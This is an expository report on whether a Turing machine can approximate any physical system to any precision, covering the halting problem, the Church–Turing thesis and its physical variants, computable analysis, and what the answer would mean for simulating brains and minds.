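# Can a Turing machine approximate any physical system, and what would that show about simulating minds?

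## The claim, and the argument from physics to simulated minds

Computers simulate the weather, the orbits of planets and the flow of air over a wing. Many physicists and philosophers think that a computer with enough memory and time could simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. This report calls that claim the approximability thesis. The thesis covers brains, since they are physical systems, and for some seventy-five years people have drawn conclusions about minds from it or from claims very like it. Those conclusions mostly belong to the philosophy of mind, while the thesis concerns physics and the theory of computation, so the argument from one to the other takes more steps than it first seems to.

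### Turing machines

The computer in question is an idealised one. The English mathematician Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelled it on a person working out a number with pencil and paper. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of squares, each with room for one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A finite table of rules fixes everything the machine does. Here is a very small one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* uses as its first example, with 0 doubling as the blank symbol:

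| State | Symbol scanned | Symbol to write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0 | 0 | right | q2 |
| q1 | 1 | 0 | right | q2 |
| q2 | 0 | 1 | right | q1 |
| q2 | 1 | 1 | right | q1 |

The machine starts in state q1 on a blank tape. It scans a 0, so the top row applies: it writes 0, moves right and enters q2. In q2 it scans another 0, so it writes 1, moves right and returns to q1. After four steps the tape holds 0101, and the machine keeps alternating forever. The two rows for a scanned 1 are never used, because the head only moves onto blank squares.

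That machine takes no input and never stops, but other machines take an input and stop when they finish. For example, a machine with four working states can add two numbers. Each number n is written on the tape as a row of n + 1 ones, with a single 0 between the two rows. The machine erases the leftmost 1, replaces the 0 between the rows with a 1, then goes back and erases one more 1. For 3 + 4, it starts with rows of four and five ones and stops with a row of eight, which represents 7. A function is Turing-computable if there is a machine that, for every input, stops after finitely many steps with the right value.

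No machine can finish writing out a number with endless decimals, such as π, so these numbers need a slightly different standard. Turing counted such a number as computable if one machine can keep producing its digits forever, eventually reaching any desired precision. The approximability thesis applies this idea to physical systems.

### One machine for everything, and what "large" means

Turing also showed that a single machine can simulate any other if the other machine's rule table is written as text. He wrote the state q2 as DAA, the state q1 as DA, and the symbols in a similar code, so that the third row of the table above becomes DAADDCRDA. A universal machine starts with this text on its tape, along with a description of the other machine's initial tape contents, head position, and state. It finds the rule that applies, copies out the whole description with the change that the rule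 prescribes, and repeats.

The output is a list of the other machine's successive states. From here on, to "simulate" a system means only to compute descriptions of the states it passes through, in order. A simulator may or may not have anything else in common with the system.

The phrase "a sufficiently large Turing machine" is slightly odd. Every Turing machine has unlimited tape, so none has more memory than another. Some have more rules, but a universal machine with a short, fixed table of rules can compute whatever a machine with a million rules computes, once those million rules are on its tape. Tasks differ in how much tape and how many steps they need. The same program can compute the tenth and the thousandth digits of π, but the thousandth takes more of both. In the argument about brains, "sufficiently large" therefore has to mean enough tape and enough time, however much that turns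 out to be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some Turing-computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. The approximability thesis is about what is computable in theory, which is much broader than what real computers can compute in practice.

### The halting problem

There are problems that no Turing machine can solve, even with unlimited tape and time. One is to determine, given any machine's rule table and input, whether that machine will ever stop. Running the machine answers the question only if it stops. If it is still going after a billion steps, it might stop on the next one or run forever.

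Suppose some machine H always gave the right answer. Then one could build another machine, D, around it. Given the text of any machine M, D uses H to find out whether M stops when M's input is M's own text, and then does the opposite: it loops forever if H's verdict was "stops", and it stops if H's verdict was "runs forever". Now give D its own text. D stops exactly when H's verdict was that it would not. H is wrong about D, so there is no such H. This is the halting problem, the standard example of an undecidable one. (Turing's own version concerned machines that are meant to print digits forever, and whether they will in fact keep doing so.)

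Turing machines can compute only a tiny portion of the functions from strings of symbols to strings of symbols. All possible rule tables can be put in a single endless list, but there are too many functions for any list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains this in correcting the common remark that computers can compute anything.

The halting problem rules out only a general method for predicting whether a machine will stop. We can still simulate any machine step by step for as long as we like, even if no general test can determine whether it will stop. "Undecidable" describes the whole family of such questions, because for any particular machine the answer is either yes or no, and a trivial program could print it.

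### The argument

With that in place, the reasoning that leads from physics to minds is short.

1. A mind depends on a brain, and a brain is a physical system.
2. A large enough Turing machine can approximate any physical system to any precision.
3. So a large enough Turing machine can approximate a brain to any precision.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Few people in this debate dispute premise 1. Even Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, describe their position as a version of strict materialism in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

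Premise 2 is the approximability thesis. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) reports that physicists broadly suppose that a Turing machine, or a "sufficiently souped-up laptop", could compute ahead of time any property of a system that an experimenter could later measure. Wolpert adds that nobody has proposed an experiment on a closed system in which the initial condition is fully specified but the result is impossible, even in theory, to compute beforehand. This lack of a counterexample gives the thesis some support, but Wolpert does not assume that the supposition is true of the actual universe. The point about experiments also concerns only closed systems. A brain takes in light, sound, oxygen and sugar, so either the simulation has to include much of its surroundings or someone has to supply the inputs as data.

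The word "mind" appears only in premise 1, and line 3 is only about approximating a brain. Concluding anything about minds from line 3, or even that anyone could carry out the approximation, requires further assumptions. People add different ones depending on which of three conclusions they want to reach.

The thesis implies only that a program for such a simulation exists. Some conclude that the simulation could be built, but this requires a further premise: that a physical computer could have enough memory and time to run the program, and that somebody could find the right equations and measure a brain's state well enough to set the program's starting state.

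Others conclude that the simulation would explain the mind. This requires the further premise that reproducing a system's behaviour by computation explains it or, in a stronger version, that the brain itself performs computations and that these account for what minds can do. The thesis does not support the stronger version, because it applies to all physical systems, stomachs as well as brains. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, objects that a property brains share with all other physical systems cannot explain mental capacities in particular.

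The boldest conclusion is that the simulation would have a mind. This usually rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material plays that role. The rule table above defines state q1 in a similar way, as the state in which the machine, on scanning a 0, writes a 0, moves right and enters q2, regardless of what the machine is made of. Functionalists likewise define pain as the state that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing, distress and the wish to make it stop. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used Turing machines to defend this view in 1960, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*. Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued that the same mental state could occur in quite different materials, such as human neurons or, in the example that *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) repeats,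 Martian hydraulics.

Even if functionalism is true, it does not follow that a simulated brain would have a mind. A simulation computes descriptions of a brain's states, and a description of something that plays a causal role need not play that role itself. The argument therefore also requires that a computer running the program actually have states that cause one another as the brain's states do, which philosophers dispute. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* uses "strong computationalism" for a position that includes all these premises, on which an artificial system running the right program would have a mind.

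### Who makes the argument

The mathematician John von Neumann gave an early version in *General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951). He started from a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about networks of simple artificial neurons. Each neuron fires, after a fixed delay, if enough of its excitatory inputs are active (one or two, depending on the neuron) and none of its inhibitory inputs are. McCulloch and Pitts showed that for any behaviour that can be defined strictly in a finite number of words, some finite network of this kind can carry it out. Von Neumann wrote that this "puts an end to" the common claim that the human nervous system does things too complicated for any mechanism.

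Von Neumann's premise was about what people can describe, while the approximability thesis is about what physics allows, but the reasoning has the same form. He acknowledged two gaps in the feasibility premise before anyone had tried to simulate a brain. The network might be too big to be practical, and it was unclear to him whether anyone could describe all of an organism's behaviour in words, even if each part could be described separately. His example was visual analogy, the ability to see that two shapes are alike. A complete account of it might run to thousands or millions of volumes, and he suspected that the shortest one available could be the wiring diagram of the visual brain.

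The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made the point more boldly four decades later. They wrote in *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) that a standard digital computer, "given only the right program, a large enough memory ...", can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs. They inferred that a suitable machine should be able to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's, and that the remaining task was to identify the function that governs human responses and write the program. As stated, the claim about computers is false, because the halting problem defines a rule-governed function that no digital computer can compute. Piccinini counts both this claim and von Neumann's passage as instances of what the philosopher Jack Copeland has called the Church–Turing fallacy. The Churchlands did not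 expect the research programme based on this reasoning to succeed, because they thought conventional computers had the wrong architecture. That is a practical objection, and it doesn't challenge the claim that such a machine is possible in principle.

More recent versions start directly from physics. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's site, the physicist David Deutsch argued that artificial general intelligence must be possible because a computer can in principle emulate whatever the laws of physics require objects to do, "in arbitrarily fine detail". Mark O'Brien, whose argument is discussed on the blog Conscious Entities (2014), assumed only that naturalism is true and that a computer can simulate any physical process to any desired precision. He concluded that human thought is essentially computational.

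Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, was more tentative in a podcast interview of December 2025. In the transcript, Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, he guesses that Turing machines "might be able to model everything in the universe", and he works on that basis "until physics shows me otherwise". He adds that if you can simulate a thing, then in some sense you have understood it. The explanatory conclusion requires this premise, which he states only in passing. He claims less in print. In the conversation in Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, he suggests that maybe "most" natural systems can be modelled by a classical computer in the limit. His main evidence is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold does show that some natural problems are more tractable than people had expected. But its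 predictions are approximations good enough for laboratory use, and no list of such successes could establish the approximability thesis, which covers every system at every precision.

Landgrebe and Smith give the fullest recent statement of the argument, in order to attack it. It says that the brain is a finite physical system, that physical laws govern how it changes, and that a universal quantum computer can simulate that change to arbitrary precision. In quantum mechanics, the state of a closed system at time t is its starting state transformed by the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H, the Hamiltonian, encodes the system's energies and interactions. Using a Turing machine instead of the quantum computer takes exponentially longer, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) mentions, but doesn't change what is computable. Landgrebe and Smith fairly reply that the simulation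 step rests on a conjecture about physics. Their main complaint, though, is that nobody has H for a brain, or could measure the initial state of its roughly 10^26 interacting particles and of the surroundings with which it constantly exchanges energy. They explicitly do not claim that the dynamics would be uncomputable once known. If so, their main complaint is an objection to expecting to build the simulation, and a defender of line 3 can accept it.

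## The Church–Turing thesis and the separate claim about physics

The Church–Turing thesis, which dates from 1936, is about calculations done by people. People who think that a computer could simulate any physical system sometimes cite the thesis, but theirs is a separate claim. The two sound alike because both are about what Turing machines can do.

### The thesis of 1936

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person employed to calculate by rote, and thousands of them worked in business, government and research. Logicians call the kind of routine they followed, such as long multiplication, an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one. The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions, and following them without error must produce the result in a finite number of steps. A person must be able, at least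 in principle, to carry it out with only pencil and paper, and doing so must require no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any function whose values can be obtained by an effective method. The converse is easy to show, because a person with enough patience could work through any machine's rule table by hand.

Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church each needed a claim of this kind to show that no effective method can determine, for every formula in a standard system of logic, whether it is provable. The mathematician David Hilbert had asked for such a method, and ruling it out required specifying what all possible methods could do. Church did this with the lambda calculus, a system for obtaining values by repeated substitution, and presented the result as a definition. The logician Emil Post objected that it was really a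 "working hypothesis", and that calling it a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) review four kinds of evidence for the thesis that were catalogued by Stephen Kleene, who named it. Textbooks usually give two of these, both inductive. The first is that nobody has found a counterexample, though people have tried. The second is that several definitions of computability that look quite different, including Turing's, Church's and Post's, pick out exactly the same functions.

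The third argument is Turing's analysis of a person calculating. What the person does next depends only on the symbols in view and their state of mind. They can see only a limited number of symbols at once and shift their gaze only a limited distance at a time. Each simple operation changes at most one symbol, and only finitely many states of mind matter. A Turing machine can imitate anyone who meets these constraints, step by step. The fourth argument treats a calculation as a deduction in first-order logic, and Turing proved that a universal machine can find every such deduction. The logician Kurt Gödel had dismissed Church's proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and seems to have accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's version.

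Some logicians think that a tightened form of these arguments amounts to a proof. Turing did not, and Copeland and Shagrir agree with him. They regard the evidence as more than sufficient, but not as a proof, because the constraints rest partly on facts about human memory and eyesight. For the question about physics, it matters more that the best evidence is about human beings, who write one symbol at a time, whereas many molecules in a gas change at once.

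### Why it leaves out storms and brains

The thesis applies only where there is an effective method. To use it to show that a Turing machine can simulate a storm, someone would first have to show that an effective method can calculate the storm's state an hour from now from its current state. The air's behaviour does not supply such a method, because the air is not following written instructions.

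Meteorologists forecast the weather with effective methods. Their numerical schemes are lists of arithmetical steps that a person could carry out by hand, given an enormous amount of time, so a Turing machine can carry them out too. How closely the results match a real storm depends on the equations and on how the air behaves. If some feature of the weather followed an uncomputable function, no effective method would predict it, but the Church–Turing thesis would still be true.

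The Church–Turing thesis covers what a person writes down while calculating by fixed rules. It doesn't cover the rest of what the person's brain does, or even the electrical and chemical activity by which the brain calculates. Extending the thesis to brains is more tempting than extending it to other physical systems, because the person calculating has a brain. In 1980 the philosopher Judson Webb tried to extend Turing's constraints from people calculating to people in general, including the constraint that there are only finitely many internal states. Piccinini replies that Turing had a good reason to impose that constraint on calculation, since the person calculating has to be able to tell the states apart and could replace each of them with a written instruction. That reason doesn't apply when the person isn't calculating. Neuroscientists ordinarily describe neural mechanisms with continuous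 quantities, and in those descriptions the mechanisms have uncountably many states.

The mistake has been easier to make because logicians, as Copeland points out in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, use "mechanical" as a synonym for "effective". If calling a procedure "mechanical" means that a clerk could do it, then it seems contradictory to ask whether a machine might carry out a procedure that no clerk could, and people have tended not to ask.

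### The Church–Turing fallacy

Copeland calls the resulting mistake the Church–Turing fallacy. Someone commits it by inferring that the mind is computational, or that a Turing machine can simulate the mind, from the Church–Turing thesis or from something Church or Turing proved. The passages from von Neumann and the Churchlands contain errors at different points.

Von Neumann held that a suitable network of artificial neurons can realise anything that one can describe "completely and unambiguously" in words. Piccinini finds the phrase ambiguous. On one reading, the argument is sound: if neural activity is computation in the relevant sense, then some Turing machine computes the same thing, and so does some network of artificial neurons, perhaps with a tape attached. But this assumes that neural activity is computation, which is what von Neumann was trying to show. Taken literally, his claim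 is false, because one can describe what a system does without having a method for doing it. For example, one can state the halting problem completely in a sentence, but no such network can solve it.

The Churchlands claimed that a universal machine can compute any "rule-governed" function, but the theorem covers only Turing-computable functions. With that correction their claim is true, and it no longer implies that a machine could pass the Turing test. That conclusion would also require showing that the function from what people see and hear to what they say and do is Turing-computable.

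This mistake can easily get into print. In the blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini reports that he was astonished to find it in his own encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence. According to the published text, if Turing's thesis is correct, stored-program computers "can reproduce mental processes".

None of this is evidence that brains cannot be simulated. Pigliucci (2013), a critic of computational theories of mind, concludes from an earlier version of the Stanford entry only that the question is open. Turing seems to have thought so too. *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak 2018) cites a 1951 BBC radio lecture in which he suggested that a computer might be unable to simulate the brain because of the brain's quantum-mechanical nature.

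### Three claims about physics

So whether the approximability thesis is true depends on physics. Since the 1980s, physicists and philosophers have proposed many claims under the name "physical Church–Turing thesis", which Copeland and Shagrir sort into three groups by strength.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Every function that a physical computing system computes is Turing-computable. | A physical computer that solves the halting problem |
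| Bold | A universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. | A finite system, whether or not it computes anything, that no program can follow to some specified accuracy |
| Super-bold | A universal Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of any physical system's behaviour to any specified accuracy. | An undecidable question about how physical systems behave |

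The bold version is the approximability thesis. Each version implies the weaker ones. If the bold version is true, one can simulate any physical computer closely enough to tell its possible outputs apart and read the answer off the simulation, so the computer cannot compute anything a Turing machine can't. The weaker versions do not imply the stronger ones. A wave whose motion no program could approximate would refute the bold version, but not the modest one, unless the wave was computing something.

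The modest version is the hardest of the three to refute, but it is too weak for the argument about minds. It implies that if brains compute, they compute only Turing-computable functions. Whether they compute at all is a separate question that is hard to settle. A computer's designer chooses which voltages count as 0 and which as 1, but nobody made that choice for the brain. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, show that the same system can often count as performing infinitely many different computations, depending on how one matches its physical states to symbols.

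The terms "modest" and "bold" come from Piccinini, who defines them differently. *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (Piccinini 2011) defends a modest thesis that applies only to processes that a finite observer could use to obtain the values of a function, so an uncomputable process that nobody could exploit would not refute it. His bold thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any physical process, and in the 2007 paper he takes this to mean compute it exactly. Any genuinely random process would refute this exact version, which is also hard even to state for systems with continuous quantities, because Turing machines work on strings of symbols.

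Piccinini's modest thesis roughly matches Copeland and Shagrir's, apart from the condition about usable processes. Piccinini treats approximation as a different question, "only superficially similar" to his bold thesis, and Copeland and Shagrir's bold thesis corresponds to that question. Their super-bold thesis has no counterpart in his scheme.

Piccinini says that a Turing machine can trivially approximate every physical system if any amount of error is acceptable. On any stricter standard, he thinks this is "far from true". He cites random systems, whose actual path no program can predict, and chaotic systems, where a simulation soon diverges from what observers see. How much these cases count against the approximability thesis depends on what a simulation has to get right and how precise its starting data may be.

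### How the bold version could hold and the super-bold one fail

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, shows the difference between following a system step by step and answering every question about it. Life consists of a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, all the cells update at once, each according to its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Under one of the four rules, a cell that is on turns off if fewer than two of its neighbours are on.

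Suppose a physical Life board could always grow at its edges. A program could work out exactly what any starting pattern would look like after any number of ticks, so the board would be consistent with the bold thesis. But some patterns of hundreds of thousands of cells behave as universal Turing machines. No method can determine, for every starting pattern of this kind, whether the machine inside it will ever halt, because such a method would solve the halting problem. The super-bold thesis is therefore false of such boards, because a general question about their whole future is undecidable even though a Turing machine can compute every state they will ever be in.

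Physicists ask questions of the same form. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky gives two examples: whether the solar system is stable, and whether a system with a known starting state moves periodically. Both questions concern behavior over unlimited time, so following the system for any particular stretch of time may not answer them, whether or not either is undecidable.

The argument about minds does not need the super-bold thesis, because a brain works for about a century at most, and the bold thesis covers everything that happens in it during that time.

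### Wolfram, Deutsch and perfect simulation

The bold thesis goes back to two papers of 1985. In one, the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed "a physical form of the Church-Turing hypothesis", on which universal computers are as powerful as any physically realizable system, "so that they can simulate any physical system". He did not specify in this statement how accurate the simulation must be. In the other, *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system".

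By "finite means" Deutsch meant that in each step only a finite part of the machine moves, that its motion depends only on a finite part, and that the rule for the motion can be stated finitely. A machine perfectly simulates a system if some program turns it into a black box that no experiment could distinguish from the system. For any preparation and measurement applied to both, the possible results have the same probabilities. Deutsch wanted a principle with the same standing as the laws of thermodynamics, and this definition uses only concepts that physics already has, such as preparation and measurement. He acknowledged that it is stricter than Turing's own wording requires.

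It also requires more than a Turing machine can do. In classical physics, the possible states of a system form a continuum. A pendulum, for example, can hang at any angle in a range. The possible inputs to a Turing machine are finite strings of symbols, which can all be put in a list. A continuum has too many members to list, so most states of the pendulum have no exact counterpart on the tape.

Deutsch's remedy was a quantum computer. One of its bits can start in any state of the form cos θ |0⟩ + sin θ |1⟩, which on measurement gives 0 with probability cos² θ and 1 with probability sin² θ. The angle θ can take any value, so the inputs form a continuum too. But the computer's programs can produce only some changes of state exactly, though they can approximate the others as closely as desired.

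Deutsch relied on the fact that real systems are never perfectly isolated. A system that exchanges even a little heat with its surroundings changes in a slightly noisy way. He showed that any such change is a weighted average of finitely many changes that the computer can produce exactly, much as any point inside a triangle is a weighted average of the corners. The computer picks one of these changes at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and its statistics then match the system's exactly. The proof covers systems whose quantum state space has finitely many dimensions. The computer can only approximate an ideal system with no noise, though as closely as one likes.

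Deutsch's principle requires a better simulation than the approximability thesis does, but it also allows a different machine, so it is not simply a stronger form of that thesis. A Turing machine can still compute every function from whole numbers to whole numbers that this other machine can.

Nielsen (2015), in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, restated the principle with two changes. He asked only for simulation to "an arbitrary degree of approximation", because he thought the principle probably fails otherwise, and he required the simulation to be efficient. The efficiency requirement, which belongs to the extended Church–Turing thesis, is the reason a quantum computer is needed. Nielsen notes that quantum computers do not expand the set of processes that can be simulated in principle, but they make some simulations fast enough to be worth attempting. If one drops the efficiency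 requirement and keeps the approximation, an ordinary Turing machine is enough, and the result is the bold thesis again.

### Gandy's argument from mechanisms

Perhaps one could derive a limit on machines from very general facts about matter, as Turing had derived one from general facts about clerks. Robin Gandy, Turing's only PhD student, attempted this in 1980. His conclusion, which he called Thesis M, was: "What can be calculated by a machine is computable." By "machine" he meant an assembly of separate parts that changes in discrete, deterministic steps. He made two physical assumptions, that there is a smallest size for the parts and that no influence travels faster than light. He then laid down four principles, which Copeland and colleagues put informally along these lines:

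1. One can describe the machine by a set of states and a rule F that turns each state into the next.
2. There is a limit to how complex the structure of a state can be.
3. The machine consists of a limited number of types of basic part.
4. What happens to each part in a step depends only on its immediate neighbourhood.

Gandy regarded the last principle as the most important, and the two physical assumptions support it. An influence can travel only a limited distance in one step, and only a limited number of parts can fit within that distance. The Game of Life meets all four conditions, although any number of its cells can change at once, which puts it outside Turing's analysis of clerks. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute anything computed by a machine that meets these conditions.

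Copeland and colleagues accept the proof but deny that it covers every machine that satisfies Gandy's physical assumptions. Their counterexample relies on general relativity, which allows spacetimes where one computer can run forever and a second can receive a signal from any point in that run within an hour on its own clock. The first computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program stops. The second writes 0, for "never stops", and changes it to 1 if a signal arrives. After the hour, the second computer has the right answer to an instance of the halting problem.

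Nothing here travels faster than light, and both computers are discrete. But the pair does not meet an assumption Gandy tacitly made in his first principle, that each state follows from the one immediately before it. If the second computer finishes with a 0, it does so because the first never sent a signal during its endless run, which has no last stage to which the rule F could apply. The pair is still deterministic in the ordinary sense, since its starting state and the laws fix the outcome.

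Physicists and philosophers dispute whether such a device is physically possible, so it is not evidence that the bold thesis is false, but it does show that Gandy's assumptions do not imply his conclusion. The theorem would be of limited use for brains anyway, because Gandy excluded analogue systems and the usual models of neural activity are continuous.

### An empirical conjecture

Little of the evidence for the 1936 thesis carries over to the bold one. Turing's analysis depends on the limits of human clerks. Agreement between different definitions did much to persuade logicians, but the bold thesis has no similar support. Piccinini observes that different authors' bold theses are often logically independent of one another. The remaining evidence is the lack of a counterexample. In 2019 Copeland and Shagrir knew of "not a shred of evidence" that even the super-bold thesis is false of the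 actual universe, although they said that it fails if some physical system can produce random digits without end. They thought it premature to call any of the three versions true.

Logic alone does not settle whether the physical principle is true, because it is logically possible for a physical system to exceed the limits of Turing machines. Deutsch points out that even addition is computable only because the laws of physics "happen to" allow devices that add. In his view the principle is empirical, like the conservation of energy. No single observation could contradict it, since there are infinitely many programs and no experiment could show that all of them fail to simulate a given system. But a theory that experiments can test could contradict it.

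Suppose a theory predicted that a device would report, within a fixed time, whether any given program halts. Physicists could test this by running the same programs on an ordinary computer and waiting. If a program halted after the device had reported that it never would, the theory would be wrong. If no such case turned up and the theory's other predictions held, physicists would have reason to accept the theory and give up the principle.

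A proof of the principle would have to start from the laws of physics, and in 2015 Nielsen wrote that nobody had managed one. Part of the reason is that physicists don't yet know all the laws, because they have yet to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. Nielsen thought that a proof for the Standard Model, the best current theory of particles, might be only a few years off. He was less sure about general relativity, with its singularities. Without a general proof, a defender of premise 2 has to show, for each established theory of physics, that a Turing machine can follow the systems it describes.

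## What it means to approximate a system to any precision

Suppose someone measured the voltage at a billion places in one person's brain, a thousand times a second from birth to death, and wrote down each value to ten decimal places. The record would be very long but finite, and for any finite string of digits there is a Turing machine that prints it, using one rule per digit. So some Turing machine can reproduce this brain's history to ten decimal places, whatever the laws of physics are. This would be true even if the brain could solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do.

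Such a machine is useless for prediction, because nobody could write its rules without already having the record. If "a Turing machine can approximate a brain" meant only that such a machine exists, premise 2 would be true of brains, but we would learn nothing about brains from it.

### One program for every case

The thesis has content only if a single program must work for many starting states, durations and error limits. Write S(x, t) for the state that a system reaches after time t from the starting state x, and ε for the permitted error. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The trivial claim is:

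∀x ∀t ∀ε ∃P: the output of P is within ε of S(x, t)

In words, for every starting state, duration and error limit, there is some program whose output is close enough. The program may be a different one each time, so it can simply print a stored answer. The claim with content puts the program first:

∃P ∀x ∀t ∀ε: P(x, t, ε) is within ε of S(x, t)

A system allows uniform approximation if one program can take any starting state, duration and permitted error as inputs and return a result within that error. This is a stronger requirement than having some program for each combination of inputs, because those programs could differ from case to case. From here on, the approximability thesis means that every finite physical system allows uniform approximation.

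Wolpert gives a formal definition of simulation with a similar structure. A system containing a computer simulates a second system if, for every starting state of the second system and every length of time, the first can be set up so that its computer halts with the second system's state after that time in memory. The set-up may vary from case to case, so whoever prepares the computer could write the answer into its memory and leave it only to halt. Wolpert closes this loophole by requiring, by default, that a Turing machine could compute the right set-up from the starting state and the duration.

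### Lookup tables

Even a uniform program can be trivial if there are only finitely many cases, because it can look up the answers in a table. For example, a deterministic system might always start in the same state and receive one yes-or-no input per second. After 100 seconds there are 2^100 possible input sequences (about 1.3 × 10^30), and the table needs a final state for each. A computer that filled in a billion entries a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish, and each further input would double the length of the table.

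Nobody will build such a table, but it is finite, so some Turing machine has it among its rules. The computer scientist Gilles Dowek uses this fact in *The physical Church thesis and the sensitivity to initial conditions* (2023), which considers Gandy's assumption that a system of finite size has only finitely many possible states. The rule that takes each state to the next is then a finite list, and it is computable for that reason alone. A program can apply the rule any number of times, so it can follow the system for any length of time. If brains were deterministic systems of this kind, the approximability thesis would be true of them whatever the rule was.

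Most physical theories describe states with continuous quantities, which gives infinitely many cases. A finite table can still cover them to a fixed accuracy if the starting states lie in a limited range (endpoints included) and the later state varies continuously with the starting state. The table divides the range into small enough cells and lists an answer for each. A tighter error limit requires smaller cells and therefore a new table. For such a system over a fixed time, the thesis adds the claim that one program can handle every error limit.

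A table of a brain's outputs would also leave out what happens between input and output. Wolman (2015), in *Simulation Quantization*, distinguishes simulations that match only a system's inputs and outputs from "intensive" ones, which also match its internal behaviour. A table could list internal states too, with longer entries, but that would not settle whether something that looks up its answers could think.

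### Computable numbers and functions

Since most values of a continuous quantity have no exact counterpart on a tape, programs take approximations as inputs and return approximations as outputs.

Turing's computable numbers are those, like π, that some machine can approximate to any desired precision. Most real numbers are not computable, because there are more real numbers than programs. *Computing over the Reals* (Braverman and Cook, 2008) gives an example of an uncomputable one. The polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The example is the number whose nth base-4 digit after the point is 1 if the nth equation has a solution in whole numbers, and 0 if it has none. Anyone who could compute this number to any precision could determine which equations have solutions, and no Turing machine can do that for all of them.

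If space is continuous, the exact starting angle of a pendulum is almost certainly uncomputable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on many current theories, even an object's change of position turns one uncomputable quantity into another. It treats this as a reason to think that strong physical versions of the Church–Turing thesis are too easy to falsify. Such changes don't falsify the approximability thesis, because the program doesn't have to produce the starting value. Someone supplies it, as accurately as the program requires. To find 2x to within 1/1000, a program can double any fraction within 1/2000 of x, even if x is uncomputable.

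Dowek's definition of a computable function g of real numbers makes this precise. There must be two computable functions, η and G, such that, for every x in the function's range of inputs and every fraction q,

|x − q| ≤ η(ε) ⇒ |g(x) − G(ε, q)| ≤ ε

We first choose the permitted error ε. The function η then gives the accuracy to which we need to know x. For any fraction q that close to x, G returns an answer within ε of the true value.

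Braverman and Cook show how to approximate e^x for x between −1 and 1. To get an error below 1/1024, one can add up the first eleven terms of the series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …. Leaving out the rest adds an error of less than 1/2048. Using a fraction within 1/16,384 of x instead of x itself adds less than 1/4096, and one can keep the rounding errors below another 1/4096. The total error is therefore below 1/1024. In general, to get an error below 2^−n, this method uses a fraction within 2^−(n+4) of x.

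If a program feeds the output of one such function into another, the required input precision increases. For e^(e^x − 1), Braverman and Cook find that x must be known to within 2^−(n+8). A program that follows a physical system step by step repeats this process many times, so it may need very accurate starting data, especially if the system is chaotic.

A rival theory, due to Blum, Shub and Smale, allows a machine to store real numbers exactly and compare them in a single step. It fits actual computing less well. Such a machine cannot compute e^x exactly, though any pocket calculator approximates it well. It can, however, solve the halting problem if given a constant whose digits encode all the answers, and there is no evidence that anyone could prepare or measure a quantity so precisely.

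### Systems balanced between two outcomes

Every function computable in this approximate sense is continuous. A program must give its answer after reading finitely many digits of the input, and it gives the same answer for every other number that fits those digits. If the function jumped at some point, the answer would be wrong on one side of the jump.

The simplest example is the step function, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others. Suppose a program's input shows only that x is within a millionth of zero. The function's value could be 0 or 1, and no single answer is within 1/3 of both. Narrowing the range to a billionth doesn't help if x is exactly zero.

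A ball on a ridge between two valleys poses the same problem. Given enough digits of the ball's starting position, a program can determine which valley it will roll into. The program needs more digits the closer the ball starts to the crest, and at the crest itself no number of digits is enough. In classical mechanics, though, the ball's position after ten seconds varies continuously with its starting position, even if very steeply near the crest, and a program can compute it to any precision. The jump appears only when one asks a yes-or-no question or asks where the ball finally comes to rest. As Dowek points out, the physical thesis concerns a system's state at a finite time, so an uncomputable final resting state would not contradict it.

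Yes-or-no questions about physical systems therefore need care near the boundary between yes and no. Ziegler (2008), in *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses*, discusses the question of whether a moving point will enter a given sphere within one second. This question is badly posed if the point just grazes the surface. Computer scientists usually add a promise that the point either enters the interior within one second or stays out of a slightly larger sphere for two seconds. They require the right answer only when the promise holds.

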